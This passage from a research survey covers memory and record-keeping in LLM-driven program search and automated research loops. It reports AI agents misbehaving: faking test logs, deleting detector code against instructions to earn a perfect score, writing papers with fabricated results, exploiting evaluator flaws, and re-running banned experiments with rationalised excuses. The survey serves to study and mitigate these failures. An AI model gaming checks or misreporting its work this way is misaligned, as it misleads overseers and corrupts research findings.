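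ALE-Bench consists of optimisation contests in which the best possible answer is usually out of reach. With 50 programs per problem, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten ALE-Bench problems. Of the two baselines, independent sampling had the higher average, mainly because conditioned sampling did badly on one problem. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that, with so few programs, building each program on the last may have committed ShinkaEvolve to a poor approach early on. Another possible explanation is that ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits a file instead of rewriting it.

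### Winners chosen by noisy scores

When a program's score varies between runs, a search may pick a lucky program instead of a good one. Gideoni and colleagues studied this with programs that call a small language model up to ten times to answer a question from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They selected each search method's best program using the 30 questions from 2024, with each question tested three times, and then tested that program on the 30 questions from 2025.

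Accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent between the two sets for every automated method, but by only about 5 per cent for a simple majority vote over repeated answers. The difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling disappeared after ten repetitions instead of three. A run of ShinkaEvolve's program had an estimated 0.49 probability of beating a run of the program from independent sampling.

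Gideoni and colleagues calculate that each question would need more than 60 repetitions to reduce the standard deviation of the accuracy to half a percentage point. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so with three repetitions it is about √20 times as large, or 2.2 points. If 50 programs are equally good, the highest measured score will on average be about 2.25 standard deviations too high, so the apparent winner would look about five points better than it is.

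A remedy that requires less testing than running every program 60 times is to test them all briefly and then repeat the test for the top fifth. With this procedure, independent sampling found a program that held up on the 2025 questions and did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

### Changing the problem instead of the search

One change to the setup improved every method's results more than switching methods did. The uncertainty inequality concerns how soon a function and its Fourier transform can both stop taking negative values. The programs search for a function using a weighted sum of standard polynomials. In the original setup, the sum had four terms, and all three methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

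Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. All three methods then reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget, an improvement about twenty times as large. Conversely, when they limited the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514.

If a few hundred independent samples already reach the best result the setup allows, even a perfect record can't improve on it. A tie between two methods may therefore be due more to the task than to their memories. A useful test needs a task on which independent sampling leaves room for improvement.

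### Tasks on which independent samples fail

Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, used tasks with plenty of room for improvement. Their system, LIMEN, writes two functions for a simulated agent that learns by trial and error, one that determines what the agent observes and one that determines its reward. LIMEN keeps its programs on islands with a MAP-Elites grid, and its prompts include a parent program, the best programs so far, and recent failures with their error messages.

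The floor uses 30 independent samples per task, the same number of programs that LIMEN evaluates in a run. Each program trained three agents from different random starting points. Training took most of the time, so matching the number of programs is a reasonable way to equalize the budget here. The table also shows how ten new agents performed when later trained with LIMEN's best program.

| Task | Average of 30 independent samples | LIMEN's best during the search | Same program, ten new agents |
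|---|---|---|---|
| Place one object beside another | 2.1% | 97% | 99% |
| Complete ordered steps across several rooms | 0.8% | 76% | 85% |
| Keep a four-legged robot steady when pushed | 21.5% | 55% | 48% |
| Follow a moving target with a robot arm | 10.9% | 67% | 45% |

Comparing an average with a best result exaggerates the gap, but Jaswal and colleagues report that even the best independent sample fell far short on every task. The later tests reduce LIMEN's lead on the two robot tasks, where the original scores were partly luck. On the other two tasks, the new agents also had longer to train, so their higher scores don't show that the first measurements were too low.

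Jaswal and colleagues repeated the search five times on the task with several rooms, and the results varied widely. Two runs reached 76 and 69 per cent, and the other three stalled below 10 per cent. The 76 per cent in the table comes from the best run. On the task of placing one object beside another, all five runs reached at least 87 per cent, so the advantage there is much more secure.

The comparison with independent samples shows that revising earlier programs in light of their results was essential on these tasks. It does not show whether the islands and the grid were also essential, because independent samples lack everything that LIMEN's prompts contain. Three random programs and their scores might have been enough, as they often were for Gideoni and colleagues.

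### Past programs and elaborate selection

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because conditioned sampling, the stronger of the two baselines, also shows the model its earlier programs. Its success against ShinkaEvolve is evidence that selecting those programs carefully adds little, but not that a search can do without them.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) reduced the memory even further. Its method is hill climbing with up to 512 separate edits of the best program in each round. With the same number of model replies, this beat repeated edits of the original program on circle packing and Erdős's minimum overlap problem, but made no clear difference on sums and differences of sets. On the overlap problem, it did not help to add several top programs, random or deliberately different programs, the output of the last run, or a short history of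 attempts with scores.

Even full program databases can beat independent sampling by only a small margin. Oved and colleagues compared three such systems with independent sampling, using equal numbers of tokens, and the systems led by 5 per cent or less in 12 of 15 combinations of system and task. The other three combinations were all on the Heilbronn problem, where the lead was 23 to 28 per cent. Most leads would also have been small with equal numbers of programs, which lowered the average lead only from 9 to 7 per cent. The systems were still improving when the comparison ended, while the independent samples had nearly stopped, so a larger budget would probably have widened the gap. The lead also depended on the model, averaging 30 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on three of the tasks.

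The result from Ning and colleagues is harder to reconcile with these. Their agents without the record still had the best program and its score, which is nearly all that Hill Sampling uses, yet they lost more than half the gain. The time each trial takes may explain much of the difference. Beck and colleagues found their best circle packing after about 7,000 model replies and their best overlap result after about 36,000, and each program ran for seconds. A search on that scale can repeat thousands of mistakes and still succeed. Ning and colleagues had 200 trials, and without the record, 123 of those trials exceeded the same time limit.

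A fuller record also improved results in the ablations of AiScientist and of the reward search by Li and colleagues, both on tasks that take a lot of compute. But a record can also help when trials take little compute. Looking up old trials helped in the LabBook ablation by Yuan and colleagues, although that search had only 30 trials per task.

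## When the record is ignored or wrong

The ablations measured the average value of a record. An average can hide cases where an agent ignores a correct entry or relies on a false one. Enforcing correct entries can help when agents ignore them, but false entries have to be found first.

### Twelve weeks at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* describes in detail how agents ignored their records. Over twelve weeks, a team at Amazon applied Karpathy's loop to two parts of its book-recommendation software and ran more than 220 experiments.

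The slower system learns an embedding for each book, so that books the same customer might buy end up close together. Its score, Recall@6, measures how often the six nearest books include the customer's next purchase. The agent rewrites the whole training script for each trial, and a trial takes 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The faster system sorts books into a hierarchy of clusters, and its score, coherence, measures how similar the books in a cluster are. The agent changes only settings and the network's design, and a trial takes 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU. A trial on the slower system costs about 760 times as much.

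Both final systems scored well above their hand-tuned versions. Recall@6 rose from 3.79 to 6.90 per cent, and coherence rose from 0.348 to 0.735. The team also describes five recurring failures. The table's middle columns show what the team observed, and the last column gives the cause it proposes for each failure.

| Failure | Slower system (60+ trials) | Faster system (150+ trials) | Proposed cause |
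|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure faults | 18% of trials | 37% of trials in the worst run | The agent has no model of the hardware's limits |
| Memory decay | About 5 cases | At least 6 cases | Limited context, no lasting memory of failures, rationalization |
| Stagnation | 5 or more trials | 5 or more trials | The agent doesn't notice diminishing returns |
| Ignoring cost | No count given | 10 trials wasted | The agent doesn't weigh information against expense |
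| Metric fixation | Not applicable | No run of 15 met all three targets | The agent treats the metric as the truth |

The team did not run experiments to test these causes. The last count is also a poor measure of fixation, because if the three targets conflict, as the team concludes, no agent could have met them all. The agent raised coherence by creating smaller and smaller clusters, until many at the deeper levels held a single book, which is better evidence of fixation.

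### Retesting 100 epochs

In the faster system, training for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) caused overfitting, meaning the model matched its training data too closely to do well on new data. The instruction file included this result and an instruction not to test it again. The agent still tested 100 epochs at least six times over several runs, and the setting failed each time. The team reports that agents justified such repeats by arguing that the context had changed.

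The slower system had similar trouble. Its agent put a forbidden file operation back into the script six times over four trials, before any training had finished. Over the whole project, about five trials repeated configurations that the record already listed as failures.

A lack of lasting memory can't explain the 100-epoch trials, because the ban was in a file that persisted between runs. Some systems, such as the one in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, make the agent reread its log every session. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) recommends a memory shared by all branches of a search, so that an agent can base its next hypothesis on everything it has ruled out. Both measures help when an agent would otherwise never see an entry, but they don't ensure that the agent will follow what it reads.

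The agent's excuse was sometimes plausible. Between runs, people enlarged the dataset and changed the kind of embedding it contained, and more data usually makes overfitting less likely. One new test after such a change would have been reasonable. The paper doesn't report when each of the six tests took place, so some may have been better justified than others.

### Prevent, redirect and persist

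The first of the team's three groups of remedies prevents bad trials from running. In the slower system, a second model called the Code Fixer rewrites each script before training starts. It replaced a reviewer that described faults but left the first agent to correct them. That reviewer had returned unreadable messages 14 times in a row, and the agent had kept restoring the forbidden operation. In its first use, the Code Fixer corrected 14 faults, one of which would have made a job meant for eight GPUs run on a single GPU for more than ten hours.

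The Code Fixer works even if the first agent ignores advice, because it changes the code itself. A harness could enforce the ban on 100 epochs more simply, by reading the setting and rejecting the trial. Automatic rejection works only for rules that a program can check, so a rule such as "don't refine an exhausted idea" still needs judgement.

When the search stagnates, meaning the best score has risen by less than 8 per cent over five trials, another model, the Criticizer, writes a few sentences suggesting a different direction. It once told the agent to stop adjusting the model and to represent directly which books customers buy together. Recall@6 then rose from 5.48 to 5.98 per cent in three trials. In the faster system, people gave this kind of direction between runs.

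The third remedy is to carry the instruction file and its findings from one job to the next. The team says this made repeated failures less frequent, but it had no comparable run without the file, and the 100-epoch trials took place with the file in use.

The cost of a trial determines which kind of prevention is worthwhile. Suppose a trial costs *C*, a check costs *c*, and the check has a probability *p* of preventing a wasted trial. The check saves money on average if

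$$pC > c$$

In an invented case where *p* is 0.1 and a trial costs \$760, a check saves \$76 on average. If a trial costs \$1, the same check saves 10 cents, so a check that costs \$1 is worth running only in the first case. The faster system therefore ran its scripts unchecked, and the harness restored the previous version after a failure. In one run, 4 of 21 trials ran out of memory, and the harness restored the previous version each time.

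Quick trials can still waste a run if nobody notices a pattern of failures. In the faster system, 11 consecutive trials failed because the evaluator couldn't finish within its ten-minute limit, and the failures stopped only when a person intervened. The team presents its rule (check first when trials are slow, undo afterwards when they are quick) as an observation from two systems, not an established principle.

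How much each remedy contributed is also uncertain. The slower system's best score was 4.17 per cent with one agent writing whole scripts, 5.48 with the Code Fixer and 6.90 with both the Code Fixer and the Criticizer. But each later version had more earlier findings to build on, so some of the gain may have come from further trials. The 6.90 is from the best of 11 evaluation dates, and the average was 6.18, still 1.63 times the hand-tuned score.

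### A test run that never happened

In Amazon's case, the record was right but the agent ignored it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents that edit their own code, produced false records that its agents then treated as true.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that wrote a log showing that every unit test had passed, though it had never run the tests. The log became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code changes as tested.

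Claude 3.5 Sonnet would sometimes write out a command and a plausible result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that this tended to happen when the context was very long and included all the earlier tool calls and their outputs. In the printed example, the model wrote that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, explained what each one verified, and said this speed was expected.

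The researchers then used the system to try to correct this behavior in its own agents. Each agent's code added special markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran, so markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a tool call. Agents could score up to 2 points, averaged over three programming tasks, for avoiding imitation and for using real tools in every call to the model.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means, including a step that removed imitated tool output from the text. Another reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes to its code. It had deleted the lines that wrote the markers, although its instructions forbade this, so the detector found no markers even though the underlying problem remained.

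The researchers had hidden the detector, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the detector. Hiding it did not prevent the cheating, because the agents could edit the code that produced the markers. If a separate program had run the tools and written the log, as the control plane does in Wong's harness, an agent could not have removed the evidence by changing its own code. The researchers still found the deletion, because the archive preserves every change and the agent it came from.

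### Papers that disagree with their files

False results can also enter a record when an agent writes up its work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents carry out research projects on 13 computer-science topics. Each agent worked on every topic three times, producing 117 papers in total, along with the code, logs and results behind them. Two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files.

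| Agent and model | Papers that disagreed with their files | Share of 39 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 2 | 5% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 12 | 31% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 30 | 77% |

The counts are calculated from the reported percentages. They include papers that described settings or components missing from the code, as well as papers with invented results. Some results were clearly invented. In one Kimi Code project, the program contained fixed target scores and produced the "result" of each run by adding random variation to them. A Claude Code paper claimed tests on 87 benchmark programs when its files supported 20.

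These faults were hard to see in the papers. An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave the average human submission to a leading conference. Reviewing agents with access to the files scored the same papers 0.85 points lower, but the reviewers were different too, so the drop can't be attributed to the files alone. Scores also depended heavily on which model did the reviewing. Codex gave the 117 papers an average of 2.89, while Kimi Code gave them 5.69.

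*FARS* reports that people who checked another automated system's papers against the code and raw outputs also found invented results. They raised this problem 21 times, about a third as often as flaws in experimental design.

A false number in a paper does more damage when another agent reads the paper instead of the log. One protection is for the agent to link every number to its source as it writes, as the system in *ScientistOne* (2026) does. An audit can then calculate the share of numerical claims that match an entry in the experiment log. Such an audit would expose a paper that claims 87 benchmarks but has results for only 20.

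It would not necessarily expose the random numbers in the Kimi Code project, because those were also in a results file. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which tested a checker on papers by nine agents, states that the checker certifies where a number came from, not whether it is correct. It also distinguishes numbers missing from the results from numbers that are in the results but attributed to the wrong thing in the agent's paper.

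*FabScore* goes further by having a coding agent read and run the code behind each reported number. Human reviewers confirmed 98.6 per cent of its fabrication verdicts, so it rarely flags a number wrongly, but this figure doesn't measure how many fabrications it misses.

### Exploits that become parents

Even a result written by a separate evaluator can be false if the evaluator has a flaw. The scheduling program that won by placing only 3 of 300 transactions was one of many such entries. Oved and colleagues found that in the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all programs had the score it produced. A harness that chose parents by score would have built mainly on these programs.

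Flaws in an evaluator are hard to foresee. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports one AlphaEvolve user's account of a program that defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant. The AlphaEvolve team had a model check each task for known loopholes before the search began, but exploits remained common. Better models may make the problem worse, since the more capable models in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* exploited the evaluator more often.

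An exploit can also push a good program out of the database. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited working storage. The evaluator did not check that programs kept only the permitted amount, so it missed one exploit. The researchers added the check, corrected the programs and tested them again. In a later run, a program found at trial 1,264 exploited code the model was not supposed to edit. By then the search had discarded the best legitimate program, from trial 1,073. The researchers were able to report that program as their result only because a copy had survived outside the active population.

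Rerunning the top programs is an obvious safeguard and need not take long. Oved and colleagues went through each run in order and reran a program only if its recorded score beat the best verified score so far. This required about six reruns per run instead of 200. If the harness had stored the number of transactions each program placed, they would not have needed to rerun any.

Repeating an evaluation with the same evaluator can reproduce the same error. In a task that involved copying data between cloud regions, the evaluator calculated the cost of a plan from prices supplied by the program it was scoring. One program supplied prices that were far too low and got the same false score every time. Oved and colleagues caught the error only by comparing the program's description of the network with the real network. Repeats with new random seeds do expose lucky scores, which is why *Building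 Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses several seeds in its evaluator.

### How one false entry spreads

The small grid used earlier shows how quickly this happens. It held four programs: A (with a score of 0.90), E (0.84), C (0.70) and F (0.60). Their task is to pack items into boxes, and the evaluator doesn't check that every item is packed.

Program G leaves out the awkward items and scores 1.20, though its true quality is poor. G is short and similar to the other programs, so it belongs in A's cell and replaces A. The model then edits G, and its children inherit the omission and the score. A longer child replaces E, and a more unusual one replaces C. The table shows how often FunSearch's formula would pick a program with a false score as the next parent.

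| State of the grid | Picks at *T* = 0.5 | Picks at *T* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| G has replaced A | 46.4% | 96.5% |
| A child has replaced E | 74.9% | 99.5% |
| Another child has replaced C | 90.9% | 99.9% |

After three replacements, the only original program left is F, which was the worst of them. The harness would still pick F about once in 11 trials at the higher temperature, but almost never at the lower one.

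The error also spreads through summaries. A model writes a digest of G: "A faster packing rule raised the score from 0.90 to 1.20." When the harness merges older digests, this becomes "Fast packing rules work better than careful ones." The merged version doesn't mention G or the missing items.

Suppose a person now repairs the evaluator and deletes G. G's children still have their old scores, and the summary still contains the advice against careful packing. To complete the repair, the person must trace and rescore all of G's descendants, restore A, E and C from the log, and remove any advice that depended on G. This is possible only if the log is complete and each piece of advice lists the trials behind it.

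### Errors that agents copy from memory

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured this kind of spread on tasks outside machine-learning research. They tested one agent that answers questions about medical records, one that plans routes for a driverless car and one that identifies attacks on a network. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar past tasks, along with the answers it gave, and uses them as examples.

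Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's answer closely resembled the stored answer, a pattern they call experience-following. This helps when the stored answer is right, but the agent also tends to repeat stored mistakes. If the harness then stores the new answer, the agent has two bad examples to draw on in later tasks.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under four rules for adding to its memory, which started with a small set of examples.

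| What the harness adds | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every answer | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Answers a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Answers that pass a check against the truth | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every answer worked less well than storing nothing new, though the difference was negligible on network attacks. To isolate the effect of errors, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving tests with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored answer with the correct one. The agent fell further and further behind this error-free version when the harness stored every answer or only those that a model approved, but it gradually caught up when the harness used the strict check.

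Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, and each task was separate, so the percentages can't be applied to an experiment loop. But a loop also has both strict and loose checks. A sound evaluator checks scores strictly, while explanations, digests and lessons usually get only a language model's opinion or no check at all.

Xiong and colleagues also tested a rule for removing bad entries. Let *fᵢ* be the number of times the agent has retrieved record *i*, and let Φₘ be the quality of its answer on the *m*th of those occasions. The harness deletes the record if

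$$f_i > n \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{f_i}\sum_{m=1}^{f_i}\Phi_m \le \beta$$

where *n* is a minimum number of uses and β is a threshold for quality. In other words, a record goes if answers based on it have usually been poor. When the harness measured quality against the truth, deletion raised accuracy on medical records from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent and on network attacks from 63.3 to 67.7. When a language model judged the quality, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, because the judge sometimes had good records deleted. A clean-up based on unreliable judgements can therefore do more harm than leaving the memory alone.

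### Prohibitions that expire

This rule can't correct a mistaken prohibition. If agents obey a ban on training for 100 epochs, they never produce a result that could show the ban is wrong. The entry stays for as long as the file does, much as the promoted lesson about LightGBM stayed after the switch to a neural network. A true entry can also become misleading. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, warns that agents tend to follow stored successes and can go wrong after only a small change in context.

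A prohibition should therefore state the conditions it was tested under and when it expires. For Amazon's faster system, the entry might list the dataset, the network, and the scores for 100 epochs and for a shorter run, and allow one new test if the training data doubles or the embeddings change. Wang's design partly does this by limiting the scope of each failure record and letting people revise the record at any time.

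None of these studies tests expiry dates on prohibitions. The closest evidence comes from another rule that Xiong and colleagues tried, which deletes records the agent has rarely retrieved in the latest period. With the strict check in place, this rule cut the medical agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302, and accuracy stayed at 39 per cent. Evidently, much of an old memory can be deleted without reducing accuracy. But those records were examples to follow, and a rarely used prohibition may still be preventing a serious mistake.

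The right interval depends on how much time a failed retest would waste. A new test of 100 epochs takes at most about an hour on Amazon's faster system, so a ban could lapse after each major change to the data. On the slower system, a test can take 19 hours on several GPUs, so a small pilot should come first. For both systems, the harness can enforce the ban until it lapses, permit a single test, and record the result with a new expiry date. The agent then can't argue its way past a ban, but it can check whether the earlier result still holds once the ban lapses.

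## When the record narrows the search

Even a record with no false entries can hinder a search. A model that reads its own past attempts tends to propose similar ones, which is called anchoring. In the earlier formula, each old program in the context *c*ₜ makes the next draw more likely to be a similar program. This helps while small changes still improve results, as they did at trial 70 of the CIFAR-10 run, but it hurts when the current approach is nearly exhausted and a better one looks quite different.

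### Signs in the log

Shrinking edits are the easiest sign of a narrowing search to measure. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, tracked agents that kept one conversation going while they worked on a programming-contest problem. The first edits were around 100 lines long. By the time a single agent had spent four dollars, it was changing only a few lines at a time and using a third or less of its original number of reasoning tokens.

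Some agents stop experimenting. On another task, which was to speed up a routine for a simulated processor, 532 of 763 turns by single agents ended without a new program, and those turns used 66.2 per cent of the money. In nearly all of them, the agent read at most one file and declared that it had reached a plateau. One agent said this at 1,710 clock cycles, though it later got down to 1,644 and other agents reached 1,077. In another session, an agent worked out a new design, rejected it because of a faulty estimate, corrected the estimate, and still didn't try the design because it looked too complex and risky.

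*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a system called CORAL stopped improving a graphics-processor routine after 231 million tokens but ran on until it had used a billion. In 98 per cent of its final 1,500 sessions, the agents used no tools. CORAL restarted its agents, but each one resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

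Edits can also look varied while the ideas behind them repeat. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) found that in loops that edit machine-learning code, the wording of the changes stayed diverse while the methods became less so, and the problem deepened over a run of 1,000 trials. Counting changed lines would not reveal this, so it helps if each log entry names the method tried.

Comparing repeated runs can show whether a stalled search has reached the limit of the problem or only the limit of its approach, which a single log can't show. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on a contest problem, and the runs levelled off at scores between 68.3 and 100. They then had a language model judge which programs took similar approaches, and used its answers to map the programs. Programs from the same run tended to stay in one region of the map, which Cai and colleagues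 call an idea basin. But on a scheduling task where scores varied less, the regions overlapped and runs moved freely between them.

Lin, Ramani and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, found a similar spread in 928 runs pooled from several researchers. They tested 24 set-ups with at least ten runs each, and in 12 the final scores fell into separate groups. On one packing problem, most runs scored either about 0 or at least 99. Some of the pooled runs came from EvoX and AdaEvolve, which build a new prompt for every trial, so a search can get stuck even without a long conversation. The harness's choice of parent programs may also confine the search.

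### Restarting from the best program alone

Tan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of history. The session is the agent's conversation, including its reasoning about every attempt. The search state is the collection of past programs with their scores and feedback. At each reset, which they call a forget, the harness gives the agents an empty session and a search state containing only the best program so far and its score. FunSearch similarly restarts a weak island from one surviving program, but Tan and colleagues restart every agent at once.

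The experiment compared one agent, four agents working separately, and a team of four that could read one another's programs and reset three times. Each method used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and had three runs per task, with the same budget of \$40 for the processor routine and \$20 for each of the other tasks. In the contest problem, a program adds dots to a grid to complete rectangles. In the grid puzzle, a program plans a route to 40 squares in as few actions as possible. The last task is to improve a five-minute training run for a small language model. The table shows average final scores.

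| Task | Better result | One agent | Four separate agents | Team with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problem | Higher | 795,000 | 964,000 | 1,103,000 |
| Processor routine, in cycles | Lower | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Grid puzzle | Higher | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Language-model training, in bits per byte | Lower | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Averaged over the four tasks, the team led one agent by 22 per cent and separate agents by 10 per cent. Its largest lead over one agent was 39 per cent, on the contest problem, and its largest over separate agents was 15 per cent, on the grid puzzle.

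These figures combine the effect of resets with the effect of sharing programs, because no team shared programs for the whole budget without resetting. On the grid puzzle, the team was already 13 per cent ahead of the separate agents before its first reset, so sharing may account for most of the 15 per cent. In language-model training, the team had reached 0.975 before its first reset, which was better than the others' final scores. The contest problem is better evidence for resetting, because the team was slightly behind at the first reset and finished 14 per cent ahead.

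A second experiment isolates the effect of the reset. Tan and colleagues took searches that had stalled on the contest problem after 30 proposals per agent. They gave each agent 30 more proposals, either in the same session or after a reset, and repeated this three times.

| Agents | Gain if they continue | Gain after a reset | Cost if they continue | Cost after a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 | $3.44 |
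| Four separate | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Resetting gave larger average gains in all three cases and cost between half and two-thirds as much, because the model no longer had to reread a long session. As expected, edits were also larger after a reset, with a median of 40 lines over the first ten proposals, compared with 6 lines without one. Both groups started from the same best program, so the smaller edits can't simply mean that a good program needs fewer changes.

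Agents that kept their history barely improved even when they shared programs, so sharing didn't prevent the stall. Tan and colleagues' conclusion that resets work best in a team is less certain. The team's gain varied widely between repeats, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, and the team started from a lower score than the separate agents. After the reset, the separate agents and the team finished with average scores of about 1,053,000 and 1,040,000, respectively.

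In one run on the processor routine, a reset and a shared program both helped a team that had stalled at 1,201 cycles. After the reset, one agent tried a new way of reading values from memory. Its first attempt took 1,409 cycles, and its second matched the old program. It then borrowed a simplification from another agent's program and reached 1,136 cycles. An agent that expected every edit to bring an immediate gain would have dropped the new approach after the first attempt.

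Resetting helps less each time it is repeated. On the contest problem, the average score rose by 11.2 per cent in the round after the first reset, by 4.8 per cent after the second and by 1.7 per cent after the third. Edits also became smaller again within each round. Across all the tasks, 32 of the 36 resets led to a new best program in the next round, though some of those programs would probably have appeared without a reset.

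### New conversations with the old files

Cai and colleagues clear less. Their method, fork-and-flush, empties the conversation but keeps the workspace, which holds all the files the agent has produced. It also starts several agents from the same files and continues with whichever does best:

1. Four agents start with empty workspaces, and each spends about 6 per cent of the budget. The one with the highest score becomes the leader.
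2. The leader works alone until the search has used 33 per cent of the budget.
3. Four new agents each receive a copy of the leader's files and an empty conversation. Each spends another 6 per cent or so, and the best becomes the new leader.
4. The leader continues alone, and the harness repeats step 3 at 66 per cent of the budget.

About 72 per cent of the budget goes to the three rounds of parallel work, and about 54 per cent goes to agents whose work the harness discards.

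The 13 tasks include packing shapes, breaking a form of encryption, locating the source of groundwater pollution and training a compact image classifier. They also include three of the four tasks used by Tan and colleagues. Budgets ranged from about \$60 to \$1,000 per run, and a typical run took 5 to 107 hours. Eleven tasks used GPT-5.6-terra and the other two used GPT-5.5.

To combine the tasks, Cai and colleagues rescaled each one so that its worst run scored 0 and its best run scored 1. Fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, a single long run 0.47, and best-of-4, which splits the budget among four independent runs and keeps the best result, 0.54. The headline gains of 66.0 and 44.4 per cent are the ratios of these averages:

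$$\frac{0.78-0.47}{0.47}\approx 66.0\%, \qquad \frac{0.78-0.54}{0.54}\approx 44.4\%$$

The rescaled scores give equal weight to tasks with very different raw gains, so they don't show that solutions became 66 per cent better. On a task about placing relay stations, fork-and-flush raised the raw score by only 0.3 per cent over a single run, from 72.59 to 72.81, while on the contest problem it more than doubled the score, from 23.71 to 57.46. Fork-and-flush had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks, which is a more robust result. The exception was the encryption task, where a single run solved 155.3 of 200 cases on average and fork-and-flush solved 144.6.

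The ablation covered 11 tasks and tested the fresh conversation and the parallel agents separately. The table gives the rescaled average and the raw scores on five tasks.

| Task | Single run | Fresh conversation only | Parallel agents only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 tasks | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Contest problem | 23.71 | 23.04 | 24.59 | 57.46 |
| Grid puzzle | 84.26 | 79.73 | 86.68 | 92.79 |
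| A second contest problem | 123.47 | 160.80 | 128.57 | 129.74 |
| Ordering 1,000 items | 24.60 | 40.73 | 30.09 | 49.52 |
| Encryption | 155.3 | 148.4 | 147.0 | 144.6 |

Clearing the conversation helped on average but lowered the score on 5 of the 11 tasks. A fresh agent can lose useful reasoning or pick a worse direction, and without parallel agents the harness has no alternative. On the second contest problem, though, a fresh conversation alone did much better than the full method. Each method had about five runs per task, so results for single tasks are uncertain.

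One run on the packing task shows why several fresh agents may be necessary. Three of four new agents stayed almost exactly where the leader had been on the map of approaches. The fourth jumped to a different region, and the search later scored 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. The jump was 43 times the usual step on one version of the map and 10 times on another, so its exact size means little, but on both versions it was much larger than any step in a single run.

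Telling an agent to be original didn't have the same effect. In each later round, two of the four agents were told to choose a different approach from the current one. If the instruction made no difference, those agents should have won half the rounds. They won 81 of 178, or 46 per cent, which is consistent with no effect.

### Removing data points from the prompt

Anchoring also occurs in short searches. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five language models choose experiments from seven sets of published results on proteins, chemical reactions, catalysts and other materials. In each of ten rounds, a model read the results so far, picked the next few candidates, and received their measurements from a lookup table.

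Each candidate was a combination of components, such as a solvent, a base and a temperature, so the researchers could count how many components differed between a new choice and those already tested. Models that reasoned before answering stayed closer to the tested candidates than all the statistical methods did, except one that deliberately changes a single component of the best candidate. Exploration came up in 92 per cent of the models' reasoning, but when they had no statistical tool, a stronger stated intention to explore didn't lead to more novel choices. An explicit instruction to explore had no measurable effect, as in fork-and-flush.

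Akke and colleagues call this context-stickiness. They also found that the models overreacted to new data, so the models were staying near the results in the prompt rather than holding to their initial beliefs.

To test the cause, the researchers gave the language models a tool with a statistical model that estimates each candidate's value and the uncertainty of that estimate. They then removed the list of past results from the prompt, leaving it available only to the tool. The language models explored more, about as much as Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks candidates partly at random, in proportion to their promise.

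Removing the list improved performance on some datasets and hurt it on others, with no clear difference overall. The researchers suspect that wider exploration helps when good candidates are scattered and hurts when they are close together, but seven datasets were too few to establish this. More exploration is therefore not enough to show that a reset worked.

### How forgetting fits with better access to history

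These experiments vary something different from the ones that found folding and lookup improve a search by giving the model more of its history, although the results seem to conflict. Tan and Cai and their colleagues tested whether to continue a long conversation at all. Tam and colleagues, who tested folding, build a new prompt for every trial, so their model has no earlier conversation to continue. They tested how much of the record each new prompt should contain.

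A system can clear an agent's conversation and keep the record. In *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), an agent ends its session when it notices it has stalled, or when rereading its context costs more than a fresh start. A new agent then searches a database of every idea, program and lesson so far. When a search had gone more than five programs without improving, a reset was followed by more frequent and larger improvements. The agents chose when to reset, though, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled test by Tan and colleagues.

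The system by Zhang and colleagues starts a new session for every trial. An agent called the Advisor reads a summary of all the evidence and assigns experiments to Workers. Each Worker sees only its assignment, its current program and feedback on its last trial.

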